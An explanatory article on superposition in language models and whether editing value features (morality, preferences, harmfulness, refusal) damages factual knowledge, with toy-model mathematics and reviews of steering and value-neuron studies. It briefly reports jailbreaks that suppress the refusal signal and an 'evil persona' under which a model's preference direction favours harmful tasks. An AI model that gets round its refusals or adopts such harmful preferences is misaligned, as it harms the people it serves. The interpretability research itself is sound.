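# Superposition and the entanglement of values with factual knowledge in language models

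## What are superposition, value features and factual features?

Superposition is the hypothesis that neural networks store information about more properties of their input than they have internal dimensions, by letting the records overlap. A network that processes text has to record many properties of it, such as which language it is in, who it mentions, whether a claim in it is true, and whether an act it describes is cruel. These properties probably far outnumber the network's dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks and gave the hypothesis the form most researchers now use.

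The overlap matters to anyone who wants to change a language model's values. Suppose a developer alters a chatbot's internals to stop it from flattering users or refusing harmless questions about poisons. If the altered parts also encode facts about chemistry or geography, the change may damage those facts. Superposition is one possible explanation for such damage, but values and facts can also be entangled for reasons unrelated to a shortage of space.

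### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, one vector runs through the whole stack. This is the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the step at layer ℓ as

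h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately, and the survey credits it with much of the retrieval of factual knowledge.

The MLP expands the residual stream into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately (the simplest such function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero), and maps the result back. The word "neurons" usually refers to the entries of this longer vector. They are natural units to study because the function treats each one separately. The residual stream has no such units. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. One could apply an invertible transformation to the embeddings and undo it in the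 next set of weights, and the result would be the same model with different coordinates.

So researchers look for directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of activations. The activation vector is then roughly a weighted sum,

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …,

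where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. To read a feature, one projects h onto a direction.

The best-known example is a factual feature that represents an entity, the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers found it in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge. Other factual features represent attributes, topics or relations. In Beckmann and Queloz's account, a fact is a learned connection between features, such as the one from Michael Jordan to basketball player. An edit can therefore damage a fact by changing either the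 features or the connection between them.

The linear picture is an approximation, and Barez and colleagues list representations that it fits badly. They also add a caution relevant to editing. When someone finds a direction that controls refusal, for example, other structures that affect refusal may remain undiscovered.

### Superposition, and polysemantic neurons without it

A space of m dimensions can contain at most m directions at right angles to one another. If a layer with m dimensions represents more than m features as directions, some of them must overlap, as some of any five directions in a plane do. A high-dimensional space can fit many more than m features with only slight overlap, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

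The price of overlap is interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split the readout of feature i, taken along a direction vᵢ, into parts. Leaving out a remainder for whatever the features do not explain, it is

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ.

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to vᵢ. A network can tolerate this interference because most features are absent from most texts, so most of the fⱼ are zero.

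Shi and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition if two conditions hold. Each feature's direction must overlap that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder must be able to recover all the features to within a stated error. The second condition excludes features that have been lost because no decoder can separate them again. The first condition refers only to directions, not to neurons.

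Take a layer with two neurons and two features, one for "mentions a dog", with strength d, and one for "describes a cruel act", with strength c. In the tidiest arrangement neuron 1 carries d and neuron 2 carries c. Now rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. The dog direction becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the cruelty direction (−0.71, 0.71). Their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so they are still at right angles. But the neurons now carry

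neuron 1 = 0.71(d − c), neuron 2 = 0.71(d + c).

Each neuron responds to both dogs and cruelty. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Yet the layer has lost no information, and there is no interference: projecting onto the dog direction gives 0.5(d − c) + 0.5(d + c) = d exactly. There are two features, two dimensions and no superposition. (An MLP neuron with a ReLU would cut off the negative values of neuron 1, so the example is about geometry and does not describe a working MLP layer.)

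Switching off neuron 2 to remove cruelty leaves a dog readout of 0.5(d − c), which is wrong whenever either feature is present. Subtracting the cruelty direction instead leaves the dog readout at d. Someone looking only at neurons would have concluded that the two features could not be separated.

Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition. Barez and colleagues make this point, citing work by Lecomte and co-authors in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They also regard superposition in large language models as still a hypothesis. Some of the evidence for it comes from sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks reconstruct activations from a few directions in a large learned set, and they have found millions of interpretable candidate features. But such methods can also find interpretable directions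 where there is no superposition.

### Three kinds of value-relevant feature

The literature uses "value" for several things. A value feature may track how right or wrong an act is (ethical evaluation), what the model is inclined to choose or do (a preference or disposition), or whether something could hurt people. A result about one of these may not hold for the others.

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) builds a morality vector by taking the difference between a model's average residual-stream activations over 48 sentences describing good acts and over 48 describing bad ones. Projections of 464 other moral scenarios onto this vector correlated with people's ratings. Projections of the sizes of animals, the temperatures of US states and the wetness of weather showed no significant correlation with ratings of those attributes. This is encouraging, though three attributes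 are a small sample of what a model knows. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes finer divisions, constructing separate directions for moral concerns such as care.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in the activations of two open-weight models. They had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, used the choices to give each task a score, and trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, to predict the scores. On one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the measured scores at about 0.87. A probe trained on a separate text encoder, which represents a task's content but not the model's valuation of it, did worse. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and they also tested whether this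 direction affects choice. When they shifted the activations on one task's tokens along it and those on the other's against it, the chance that the model picked the first task went from about 1 percent at one end of the range of strengths to about 99 percent at the other.

The example for harm comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Their harmfulness direction is the difference between average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, measured at the last token of the instruction. They measured the direction for refusal, which is a disposition, later, at the end of the whole prompt. To tell the two directions apart, they took harmless instructions, such as a request for how to kill the lights in a room, and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. They then steered the model, which means adding a direction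 to its activations while it runs. Steering with the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer to yes, but the model still answered no when they used the refusal direction.

### Where the line to facts blurs

The sentence "this compound is lethal" states a fact of toxicology, but it is also strong evidence that a request involving the compound bears on harm. It is therefore not obvious whether a feature that responds to the sentence is factual or value-relevant. Varying the request helps to distinguish them, because the compound is equally lethal whether the user asks how to store it safely or how to slip it into someone's food. A feature that is equally active for both questions tracks the fact, while one that is much more active for the second tracks the harmfulness of the request. Lethality and harmfulness occur together so often in ordinary text that an experimenter who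 does not vary them separately may well extract a mixture of the two.

Some concepts are hard to treat even this way. Philosophers call "good" and "wrong" thin concepts, and "cruel", "kind" and "courageous" thick ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016), applying a thick concept involves both evaluation and a good deal of non-evaluative description, and its entry covers the question of how the two combine. If a model has a feature for cruelty, it is unclear what it would mean to remove the evaluation and keep the description.

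The definition of a disposition can involve facts. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a paper on controlling a model's persona, describes sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear "even at the cost of factual accuracy". A clean edit against sycophancy should therefore change the factual answers that the model distorted to please someone, while preserving the knowledge behind them. Gilg and colleagues found that their preference vector, trained only on choices between tasks, also separates true statements from false ones, with a gap of about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma. They interpret this as the vector generalising, since the default assistant prefers saying true things. That explanation seems likelier, but the result does not rule out that the vector partly encodes truth itself.

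A model can also represent a moral view without holding it. To continue a villain's speech, for example, it has to represent the villain's morals. Gilg and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the model an evil persona. The preference vector scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below benign ones on the same topics under the default assistant, but 1.15 points above them under the evil persona. The vector evidently represents the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. Zhao and colleagues report a related gap between representing harm and acting on it, in which some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) lower the refusal signal while the activations still mark the request as harmful.

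The same caution applies to the morality vector. It predicts how wrong people think an act is, which is a fact about the world. Editing the vector might damage what the model knows about human moral opinion without much changing how it behaves.

### Four ways a value and a fact can be entangled

Entanglement here means that changing one feature also changes another. This can happen in at least four ways, and several may apply to the same pair of features.

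In the mildest form of entanglement, the value and the fact share neurons. Their directions may still be perpendicular, as in the example of the dog and the cruel act. Switching off or rescaling the shared neurons would change both the value and the fact, but an edit along the value direction could leave the fact unchanged.

Features can also overlap because the model has too few dimensions to give each its own, which is superposition in its original sense. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls this incidental interference. For example, marine biology and abstract algebra almost never appear in the same text, so a model can use the same dimensions for both and tell from context which is meant. Editing a value feature stored this way would disturb facts unrelated to it in meaning, and the disturbance should be smaller in a wider model, other things equal.

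Directions can also overlap because the concepts are related or occur together. Ivanov and colleagues call overlap that reflects relations between concepts structural interference. Their example is the days of the week, which may share a subspace because the model needs their order and cycle. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied word-occurrence data from internet text and found that correlated features can be arranged so that they interfere constructively, meaning that when both are active, each supports the readout of the other. Poison and harm are an obvious candidate for such a pair. In that case, removing the value direction would also remove part of what the model uses to represent the fact, and extra dimensions would not necessarily prevent this. Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition covers both this case and the previous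 one, because it requires only that directions overlap and can still be decoded. Describing two features as "in superposition" therefore does not explain why they overlap.

Finally, two distinct directions can feed the same later computation. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions are an example, though neither is a factual feature. Raising harmfulness can cause refusal, presumably because later layers use harmfulness to decide whether to refuse. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports two refusal-related directions about 75 degrees apart and notes that such a separation does not by itself establish independence under intervention. A value and a fact might both feed the computation that composes an answer to a toxicology question, which could draw on the lethality of the compound and the harmfulness of the request. Editing the harm feature could then change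 or suppress the factual answer even though the fact stayed intact in the activations, and the angle between the two directions could not be used to predict this.

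## When do features share directions, and what does that do to an edit?

The angle between two directions determines how much an edit along one changes a reading taken along the other, although it does not show whether both feed the same later computation. It therefore matters which features a network places close together. The best controlled evidence on which features those are comes from small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on artificial data. Because they invented the features, they knew exactly what each network had to store and could look up which direction it used for each one.

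### A network with too few dimensions

The input to one of these networks is a list f of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector h with only m entries, fewer than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is wᵢ, the direction of feature i, so h is a weighted sum of feature directions, as in the linear picture of a language model's activations. To read feature i back, the network projects h onto wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias), and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to shrink the error Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i counts. In a language model, the nearest counterpart to importance is how much a feature helps to predict text.

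Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The error then behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)².

The first sum shrinks as more features get directions of full length, and the second grows with every overlap. Elhage and colleagues, following earlier work by Saxe and co-authors, report that the increase in the second sum always cancels the decrease in the first. The best linear network therefore uses its m dimensions to represent the m most important features and drops the rest.

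The ReLU changes this because it sets negative readings to zero. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. The network reads the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct unless both features are active, in which case h is 0 and both features are read as absent. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the total squared error averages 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and treating the other as always absent gives an average error of p. Sharing therefore gives the lower error whenever p is below a half, and for features active one time in a hundred the errors are 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without. The best linear readout of h captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

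The trained networks showed the same pattern. A network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five, as a pentagon. In networks with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only as sparsity rose further. The networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in a shared dimension, and giving it a dimension of its own.

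How often a feature is active also affects how much it overlaps with others. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in the pentagon active more often than the other four, those four moved away from it. By this logic, a value feature that is active in much of a model's text and important for prediction should overlap less with other features than a rare one, such as a feature for an unusual kind of cruelty. Editing the common feature should therefore disturb other features less.

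### Which features end up together

Real features are rarely independent. For example, lethal compounds and harmful requests appear in the same texts. To imitate this, Elhage and colleagues built sets of features that were always active together. With two pairs of features in two dimensions, the networks placed the members of each pair at right angles, because features that are active at the same time have the most opportunity to interfere with each other. With three pairs in two dimensions, there wasn't room for this, and the networks placed the members of each pair side by side. They placed features that never occurred together in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference.

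Correlated features can also merge. In an experiment with three correlated pairs, all six features kept their own directions when they were active up to about 5 percent of the time. As they became active more often, one pair after another collapsed into a single direction representing the sum of its two features, a + b, and the network lost the difference a − b.

Suppose a layer collapses the features "this compound is lethal" and "this request is harmful" into one. No edit at that layer could then change one and leave the other alone, because the activations would no longer contain the difference between them. A large language model presumably keeps them separate, since a question about storing a poison calls for a different continuation from a question about administering it. A small model, or a layer with little spare capacity, might collapse them.

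Correlated features do not always overlap. In one of the experiments, a network had only ten dimensions for two sets of ten correlated features. The directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps fell between the sets. If language models did the same, the direction for harmfulness would be nearly perpendicular to those for the facts of toxicology and would overlap with those for topics that seldom come up beside it. However, the correlated features that Prieto and co-authors studied did overlap, and Shi and colleagues note that this happened under a tight bottleneck or with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. They conclude that the outcome depends on the statistics of the features and the training objective, not on correlation alone. The theory therefore allows the directions for a value and a related fact to be either close together or well separated,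 and only measurements on real models can show which is the case.

### How much room a feature gets

Elhage and colleagues measure a feature's share of the available space by its dimensionality,

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1. Each member of an opposite pair has ½, each corner of an equilateral triangle ⅔, and each corner of a regular pentagon ⅖. Shi and colleagues show that this is the same quantity as the "capacity" that Scherlis and co-authors defined in a related model, and that the capacities of all the features cannot add up to more than m. In that related model, the most important features get a full dimension, the least important get nothing, and a group in between may share. Sharing pays there only if the features have heavier tails than a bell curve, which rare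 features usually do.

The limit on total capacity matters for editing because it sets a minimum on the average overlap between features. If all n directions have length 1, then 1/Dᵢ is 1 plus the sum of squared cosines between feature i and every other feature. Averaged across features, that sum must be at least (n − m)/m. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is about 243, while random directions give about 244. No arrangement can therefore make the average overlap much smaller than chance does, but it can change how the overlap is distributed, for instance by sparing a few important features or by concentrating the overlap on a few neighbours.

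Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the layer width needed for accurate readings, even when features share directions, depends mainly on k, the number of features active at once, and only logarithmically on the total number n. They require one fixed linear readout to recover every feature to within an error ε, for every combination of up to k active features with strengths between −1 and 1. A width of order k² log n is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. If the decoder may instead search for the sparsest set of features that could have produced h, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough. This is an older result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

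The square comes from covering the worst case, in which all k active features push a reading the same way. Each overlap then has to stay below about ε/k, and fitting many directions with overlaps that small takes a width proportional to (k/ε)². In most inputs the pushes have mixed signs and largely cancel. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves that for any fixed set of active features a width of order k log n is then enough, with high probability, even for a linear readout. The proof assumes random directions, which is a strong assumption about a trained network.

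Both analyses of linear readouts also assume that no feature exceeds its normal maximum strength. Ordinary inputs presumably keep features within that limit, but steering experiments often push them past it.

### What an edit to a value does to a fact

Take a unit direction v for a value, such as the harmfulness of a request, and a unit direction u for a fact, such as the lethality of a compound. Let c = v·u be the cosine of the angle between them. Steering with strength a replaces h by h + av. A later layer that reads the fact along u then receives

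u·(h + av) = u·h + ac.

Removing the value direction replaces h by h − (v·h)v, and the reading becomes

u·h − c(v·h).

Steering therefore changes the reading by ac, and removal changes it by −c(v·h). If a feature's normal maximum strength is 1, then a = 10 is comparable to the strength used in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment.

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a typical size of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Steering along a value's direction with a = 10 therefore shifts the reading of a typical unrelated fact by about 0.16. The cosines closely follow a bell curve, so among a million such facts, about 2,700 readings shift by more than three times that amount, and the largest shift is around 0.8. If a fact's direction has a cosine of 0.25 with the value's direction, its reading shifts by 2.5, two and a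 half times what the fact itself contributes at full strength.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would practically never have a cosine as large as 0.25. Garg and colleagues use a standard bound in which the probability that a random pair reaches a cosine of c in m dimensions is at most 2·exp(−mc²/2), which here is below 1 in 10⁵⁵. This assumes that the features spread over all 4,096 dimensions. If they mostly occupied 256 of them, a typical cosine would be 0.06, and a few dozen features in a million would reach 0.25 with a given feature by chance. Vompa acknowledges that language model activations are not uniform overall, so the features probably have fewer than 4,096 dimensions to spread over in practice.

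Removing a feature's direction usually disturbs other features less than steering along it, because removal can only take away signal that is already present. Suppose the value and the fact are both active at strength 1, nothing else is active, and c is 0.25. Before the edit, the reading along the fact's direction is 1.25, because the value adds 0.25. After the edit, it is 0.94. The edit removes the value's contribution and about 6 percent of the fact's own signal, because a fraction c² of that signal lay along v. Whether a reading of 0.94 counts as damage depends on how training adapted the later layers. If training tuned them to the overlap between related features, 1.25 was the normal reading and the drop to 0.94 is damage. If the two directions are opposite (c = −1), removing the value also removes the fact completely.

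These formulas assume that the later layer reads the fact along u, the same direction that represents it, but Garg and colleagues point out that it need not. They distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the feature adds to h, from its probe vector, which a later layer uses to read it. If the probe vector for the fact is q, steering changes the reading by a(q·v), which does not depend on the cosine between u and v. In their example, "cat" and "happy" have representation vectors at an oblique angle, yet each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's representation, so increasing one feature does not change the reading of the other. They also construct cases in which all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction and the probes still work. These cases require long vectors. If both kinds of vector have lengths near 1, accurate reading requires each probe to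 line up with its own feature, and different features to be nearly perpendicular. A measured cosine of 0.25 is therefore a good reason to expect a side effect, but does not prove there is one.

A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation would leave its estimate of the fact unchanged, however large a is, provided it identifies the right combination of features. This is because the edited vector h + av is exactly what the layer would contain for an input with more of the value and the same amount of everything else. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement decoders of this type, but this does not imply that training produces them.

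### When later layers filter the shift

Even with a linear reading, a small shift may not change what the network does next. In the toy model, the bias bᵢ is often slightly negative, so the output for a feature stays at zero until its reading passes a threshold. Elhage and colleagues found that the networks compensated with slightly longer feature vectors, which kept active features reconstructed at about the right strength.

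A threshold of 0.5 removes a shift of 0.16 in the reading of an absent fact, but a shift of 2.5 comes through as 2.0, so the later layers receive a strong signal for a fact that isn't in the text. This protection fails quickly as the edit gets stronger. The following figures assume a million facts in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, all absent from the text, with no other interference.

| Steering strength a | Typical shift | Largest shift | Absent facts pushed past 0.5 |
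|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.4 | none |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.8 | about 700 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 1.5 | about 55,000 |

When the strength doubles from 5 to 10, a harmless edit starts to produce several hundred false signals, and doubling it again, to 20, produces about 80 times as many. An experimenter who saw no side effects at low strength would have little basis for predicting them at high strength.

Ordinary interference uses up part of the same margin. A hundred active features at full strength disturb an unrelated reading by about √100/64, or 0.16, the same as the typical effect of steering at strength 10. (In general, steering at strength a disturbs unrelated features as much as a² extra features becoming active at once.) Either disturbance alone would push about 700 absent facts past the threshold, and the two together would push about 12,000. An edit that is clean on a simple prompt may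 therefore not be clean on a complicated one.

The threshold also doesn't protect facts that are present. If a fact's readout is 1 before the threshold and 0.5 after it, a shift of +0.16 or −0.16 changes the 0.5 to 0.66 or 0.34.

Adding v can also weaken features that don't overlap with it, because many language models rescale the residual stream to a fixed length before each layer reads it. If a hundred nearly perpendicular features are active at strength 1, h has a length of about 10, and adding 10v lengthens it to about 14. Rescaling then shrinks every other reading by 29 percent, including readings perpendicular to v. Vompa observes that rescaling leaves the ratio of signal to interference unchanged, but a fixed threshold does not shrink with the readings. If the threshold subtracts 0.5, a fact with a reading of 1 used to come through as 0.5 and now comes through as 0.21. Strong steering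 can make a model worse at everything for this reason alone, so any test of whether values and facts are entangled should compare the value direction with a random direction of the same length.

### Two predictions

If limited dimensions are the only cause of overlap, steering a value should slightly disturb a very large number of facts. These facts should be unrelated in meaning to the value, some readings should rise while others fall, and the affected facts should differ in a model trained from a different starting point. The typical shift should also be inversely proportional to the square root of the width. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions would halve it, from 0.16 to 0.08 at strength 10, and at that size a threshold of 0.5 would filter out nearly all of the disturbance.

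If related meaning is the cause, the same edit should disturb only a few facts, but disturb them a lot. A person should be able to guess which ones. An edit to harmfulness, for example, should disturb facts about poisons and weapons, and similar facts should shift the same way. The same facts should be affected in different models, and widening the model should help much less.

In Elhage and colleagues' networks, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features stored. If language models also store proportionally more features as they get wider, an edit to a wider model shifts each fact less but shifts more facts, and the total disturbance stays about the same. A benchmark that adds up errors over all of a model's knowledge could then show no improvement, so the shift has to be measured in individual facts.

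The toy networks also show that lack of space can produce a few large side effects. Their features formed opposite pairs and pentagons in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so each feature overlapped heavily with one or a few others and not at all with the rest. Such small groups hold only two or three features per dimension, so 4,096 dimensions could fit ten thousand features this way but not a million. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly peculiar to their setup, and Scherlis and co-authors' model tends to form one large group instead. Still, when an edit to a value causes a large shift in a single fact, the cause may be lack of space rather than related meaning. A better test is whether the facts with large shifts are related to the value.

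Even then, the cause may be a shared later computation rather than overlap. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to check whether the edit changed the reading of the fact in the edited layer, as well as whether it changed the answer.

### What the toy model leaves out

The toy network only has to copy its input. The layers of a language model also compute new features from old ones, so a small error may grow, or a later layer may correct it. Elhage and colleagues trained some networks to compute absolute values in superposition, which shows that computation with overlapping features is possible, but that task is much simpler than answering a question about chemistry. Two features also count as related in these experiments only because they are active at the same time, whereas lethality is also related to harmfulness as a reason for judging a request harmful.

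More superposition may not always make a network more fragile, whether to attacks or to edits. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small adversarial changes in the input as superposition formed, because an attacker could exploit many slight overlaps at once. This suggests that training a network to resist such attacks should reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on image classifiers, using sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer holds per neuron. On simple tasks with capacity to spare, adversarial training increased the estimate while making the networks more robust. It reduced the estimate on harder tasks or in smaller networks. These findings depend on how accurately the autoencoders estimate the number of features.

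The most practical gap is that the toy experimenters knew the true directions. In a language model, someone has to estimate v, usually from examples, and the estimate may include part of the fact's direction, u. If the true directions for harmfulness and lethality are perpendicular but the estimate is v + 0.25u, its cosine with lethality is 0.24. Steering along it at strength 10 moves the lethality reading by 2.4, almost as much as a true overlap of 0.25 would, even though the network's own directions don't overlap.

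## Do the neurons that carry values also carry facts?

Researchers have to estimate a value's direction, but each neuron is a fixed entry in an MLP layer. They could therefore list the neurons involved in a value and those involved in a fact, then count how many appear in both lists. Five studies from 2024 to 2026 supply parts of this comparison, but none reports that count. In the four that concern values, the value-relevant feature is a disposition to say, choose or refuse certain things.

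### How researchers find value neurons

To find neurons that carry values, researchers usually look for ones that behave differently when a value is involved, then alter them to see whether the model's answers change.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, used the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which groups basic human values into four dimensions: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. For each dimension they generated descriptions of people who hold the value and of people who hold its opposite. They told a model to take on one of these characters and answer a question about an everyday dilemma, and they recorded which MLP neurons were active. If p⁺ is the share of prompts on which a neuron is active under the value's description, and p⁻ the share under the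 opposite description, the neuron's score is

δ = p⁺ − p⁻.

A neuron counts as a value neuron if δ is at least 3 percentage points in either direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4 percent of neurons pass this test, or at most 57 in a layer of 14,336. Most are in the middle layers.

To strengthen a value, Su and colleagues multiplied the activations of the neurons that favour it by 1 + 2δ and set any positive activations of the opposing neurons to zero. An automatic grader then scored from 1 to 5 how strongly the model's answers expressed the value. With these edits, Llama-3.1-8B's scores ranged from 4.08 for self-enhancement to 4.68 for openness to change. Editing the same number of random neurons made no substantial difference. The method also worked on three other models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters.

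This is good evidence that the selected neurons contribute to the values a model expresses, but not that they do nothing else. A neuron that is active on 62 percent of the prompts for a value and 58 percent of those for its opposite passes the test, although it must also be responding to something besides the value. The search cannot reveal what that is, because every prompt is about a value. A few neurons may also pass by chance. Su and colleagues had an average of 3,750 prompts per dimension. Even with that many on each side, a neuron that is active half the time regardless of the value would show a gap of more than 3 percentage points in about one in a hundred cases, though using the same questions on both sides would make this rarer.

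The two halves of the edit also differ a lot in strength. When a neuron only just passes the test, the edit raises its activation by 6 percent if the neuron favours the value, but removes all of its positive activation if the neuron opposes it. If an opposing neuron also helps the model recall a fact, the edit removes that help too. Su and colleagues did not look for such losses. They had GPT-4o grade text quality, which fell as they edited more neurons, but they told it to ignore whether the information was accurate. Their stated limitations include not evaluating factual responses.

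Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Whispers of Values*, studied twelve Chinese social values, among them patriotism, justice and the rule of law, in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fed each model stories about dilemmas, together with two possible choices and a rationale for the one that upholds the value. For each neuron they measured how often it was active on the stories for each value, rescaled the twelve frequencies to sum to 1, and calculated the entropy

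H = −Σ p̂ₖ log p̂ₖ.

The entropy H is zero for a neuron that is active on the stories for only one value and about 2.5 for one that is equally active on the stories for all twelve. They selected the 1.5 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy for English stories (about 6,900 neurons in Mistral-7B) and the lowest 2 percent for Chinese stories (about 9,200). Setting the neurons for a value to zero usually reduced the model's support for choices that uphold that value, and the neurons selected with Chinese stories had larger effects.

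Neither 0.4 percent nor 1.5 percent measures how much of a model is devoted to values, since the researchers chose the thresholds.

The neurons for different values overlapped, most clearly those for justice and the rule of law. Switching off the neurons for either of these affected support for the other more than support for most values. The two seem to be entangled because their meanings are related. The overlaps were larger in Chinese, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the language's richer semantics and flexible vocabulary. A simpler explanation is that they selected a third more neurons in Chinese, and longer lists share more members by chance. They did not compare the English neurons with the Chinese ones, or either set with neurons for facts.

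Their selection rule also makes it easy to mistake a topic for a value. They define prosperity partly as economic growth and military strength. A neuron for economics or the armed forces would activate more often on stories about prosperity than on stories about friendliness, so it would have low entropy and count as a prosperity neuron, even though it would be a factual feature in the terms used here. Su and colleagues' comparison of opposites is less prone to this mistake because people with opposite values can face the same dilemma, but the descriptions still differ in wording.

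### What else the neurons respond to

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) selected neurons by what they add to the residual stream, not by when they are active. For each of Schwartz's ten basic values, they computed two directions, one from responses in which the model expressed the value without being prompted to (intrinsic expression) and one from responses in which a system prompt told it to hold the value (prompted expression). Like the morality vector, each direction is a difference between two averages, here over responses that express the value and responses that do not.

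An MLP neuron multiplies its output weights, a fixed vector, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Han and colleagues projected each neuron's output weights onto the plane that contains the two value directions and kept the neurons with the longest projections. They sorted these into neurons aligned with what the two directions share and neurons aligned with what is specific to one of them. Increasing the activations of either group made the models express the value more, and the neurons aligned with the shared part often had the larger effect.

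This rule ignores when a neuron is active, so Han and colleagues investigated that separately. They ran 50,000 short excerpts of web text through each model, then had GPT-4o-mini describe what the ten excerpts that most activated a neuron had in common. Some descriptions do not fit the neuron's value at all, but many do. In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron for tradition responds to religious and spiritual practices, and in Llama-3.1-8B several neurons for universalism respond to social justice or climate change.

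| Value | Model | Layer | What the neuron responds to, according to the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | Mathematical notation |
| Self-direction | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | Names of countries and regions |
| Tradition | Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | Names of places, institutions and streets |
| Benevolence | Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | Biomedical terms, especially about immunology and cells |
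| Security | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | Offensive positions in American football |
| Achievement | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | Scorpion, a character in the video game *Mortal Kombat* |

None of the nine neurons listed for achievement in Llama-3.1-8B has a description related to achievement. Five respond to function words such as "the" and "of", three to names, acronyms or capital letters, and one to Scorpion. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same three neurons top the lists for both conformity and power, and one of them responds to words such as "daily" and "annual".

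These descriptions seem to be the most direct evidence in the five studies that value neurons also carry facts, but they exaggerate the case. The ranking uses the length of each neuron's projection onto the value plane, which favours neurons with large output weights even if most of their output goes elsewhere. A neuron with output weights of length 3 and a cosine of 0.1 with the plane has a projection of 0.3, so it ranks above a neuron of length 0.5 with a cosine of 0.5, whose projection is 0.25. The notation neuron may therefore write mainly about notation and only slightly about self-direction. Five of the six neurons in the table are also in the first seven layers or so, whereas steering with the value directions worked best in the middle layers. The directions in early layers may reflect the wording of the responses more than their values.

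The descriptions can also leave out topics that activate a neuron, because they are based on only the ten excerpts, out of 50,000, that activate it most strongly. A neuron whose description mentions only social justice could be moderately active on thousands of excerpts about something else.

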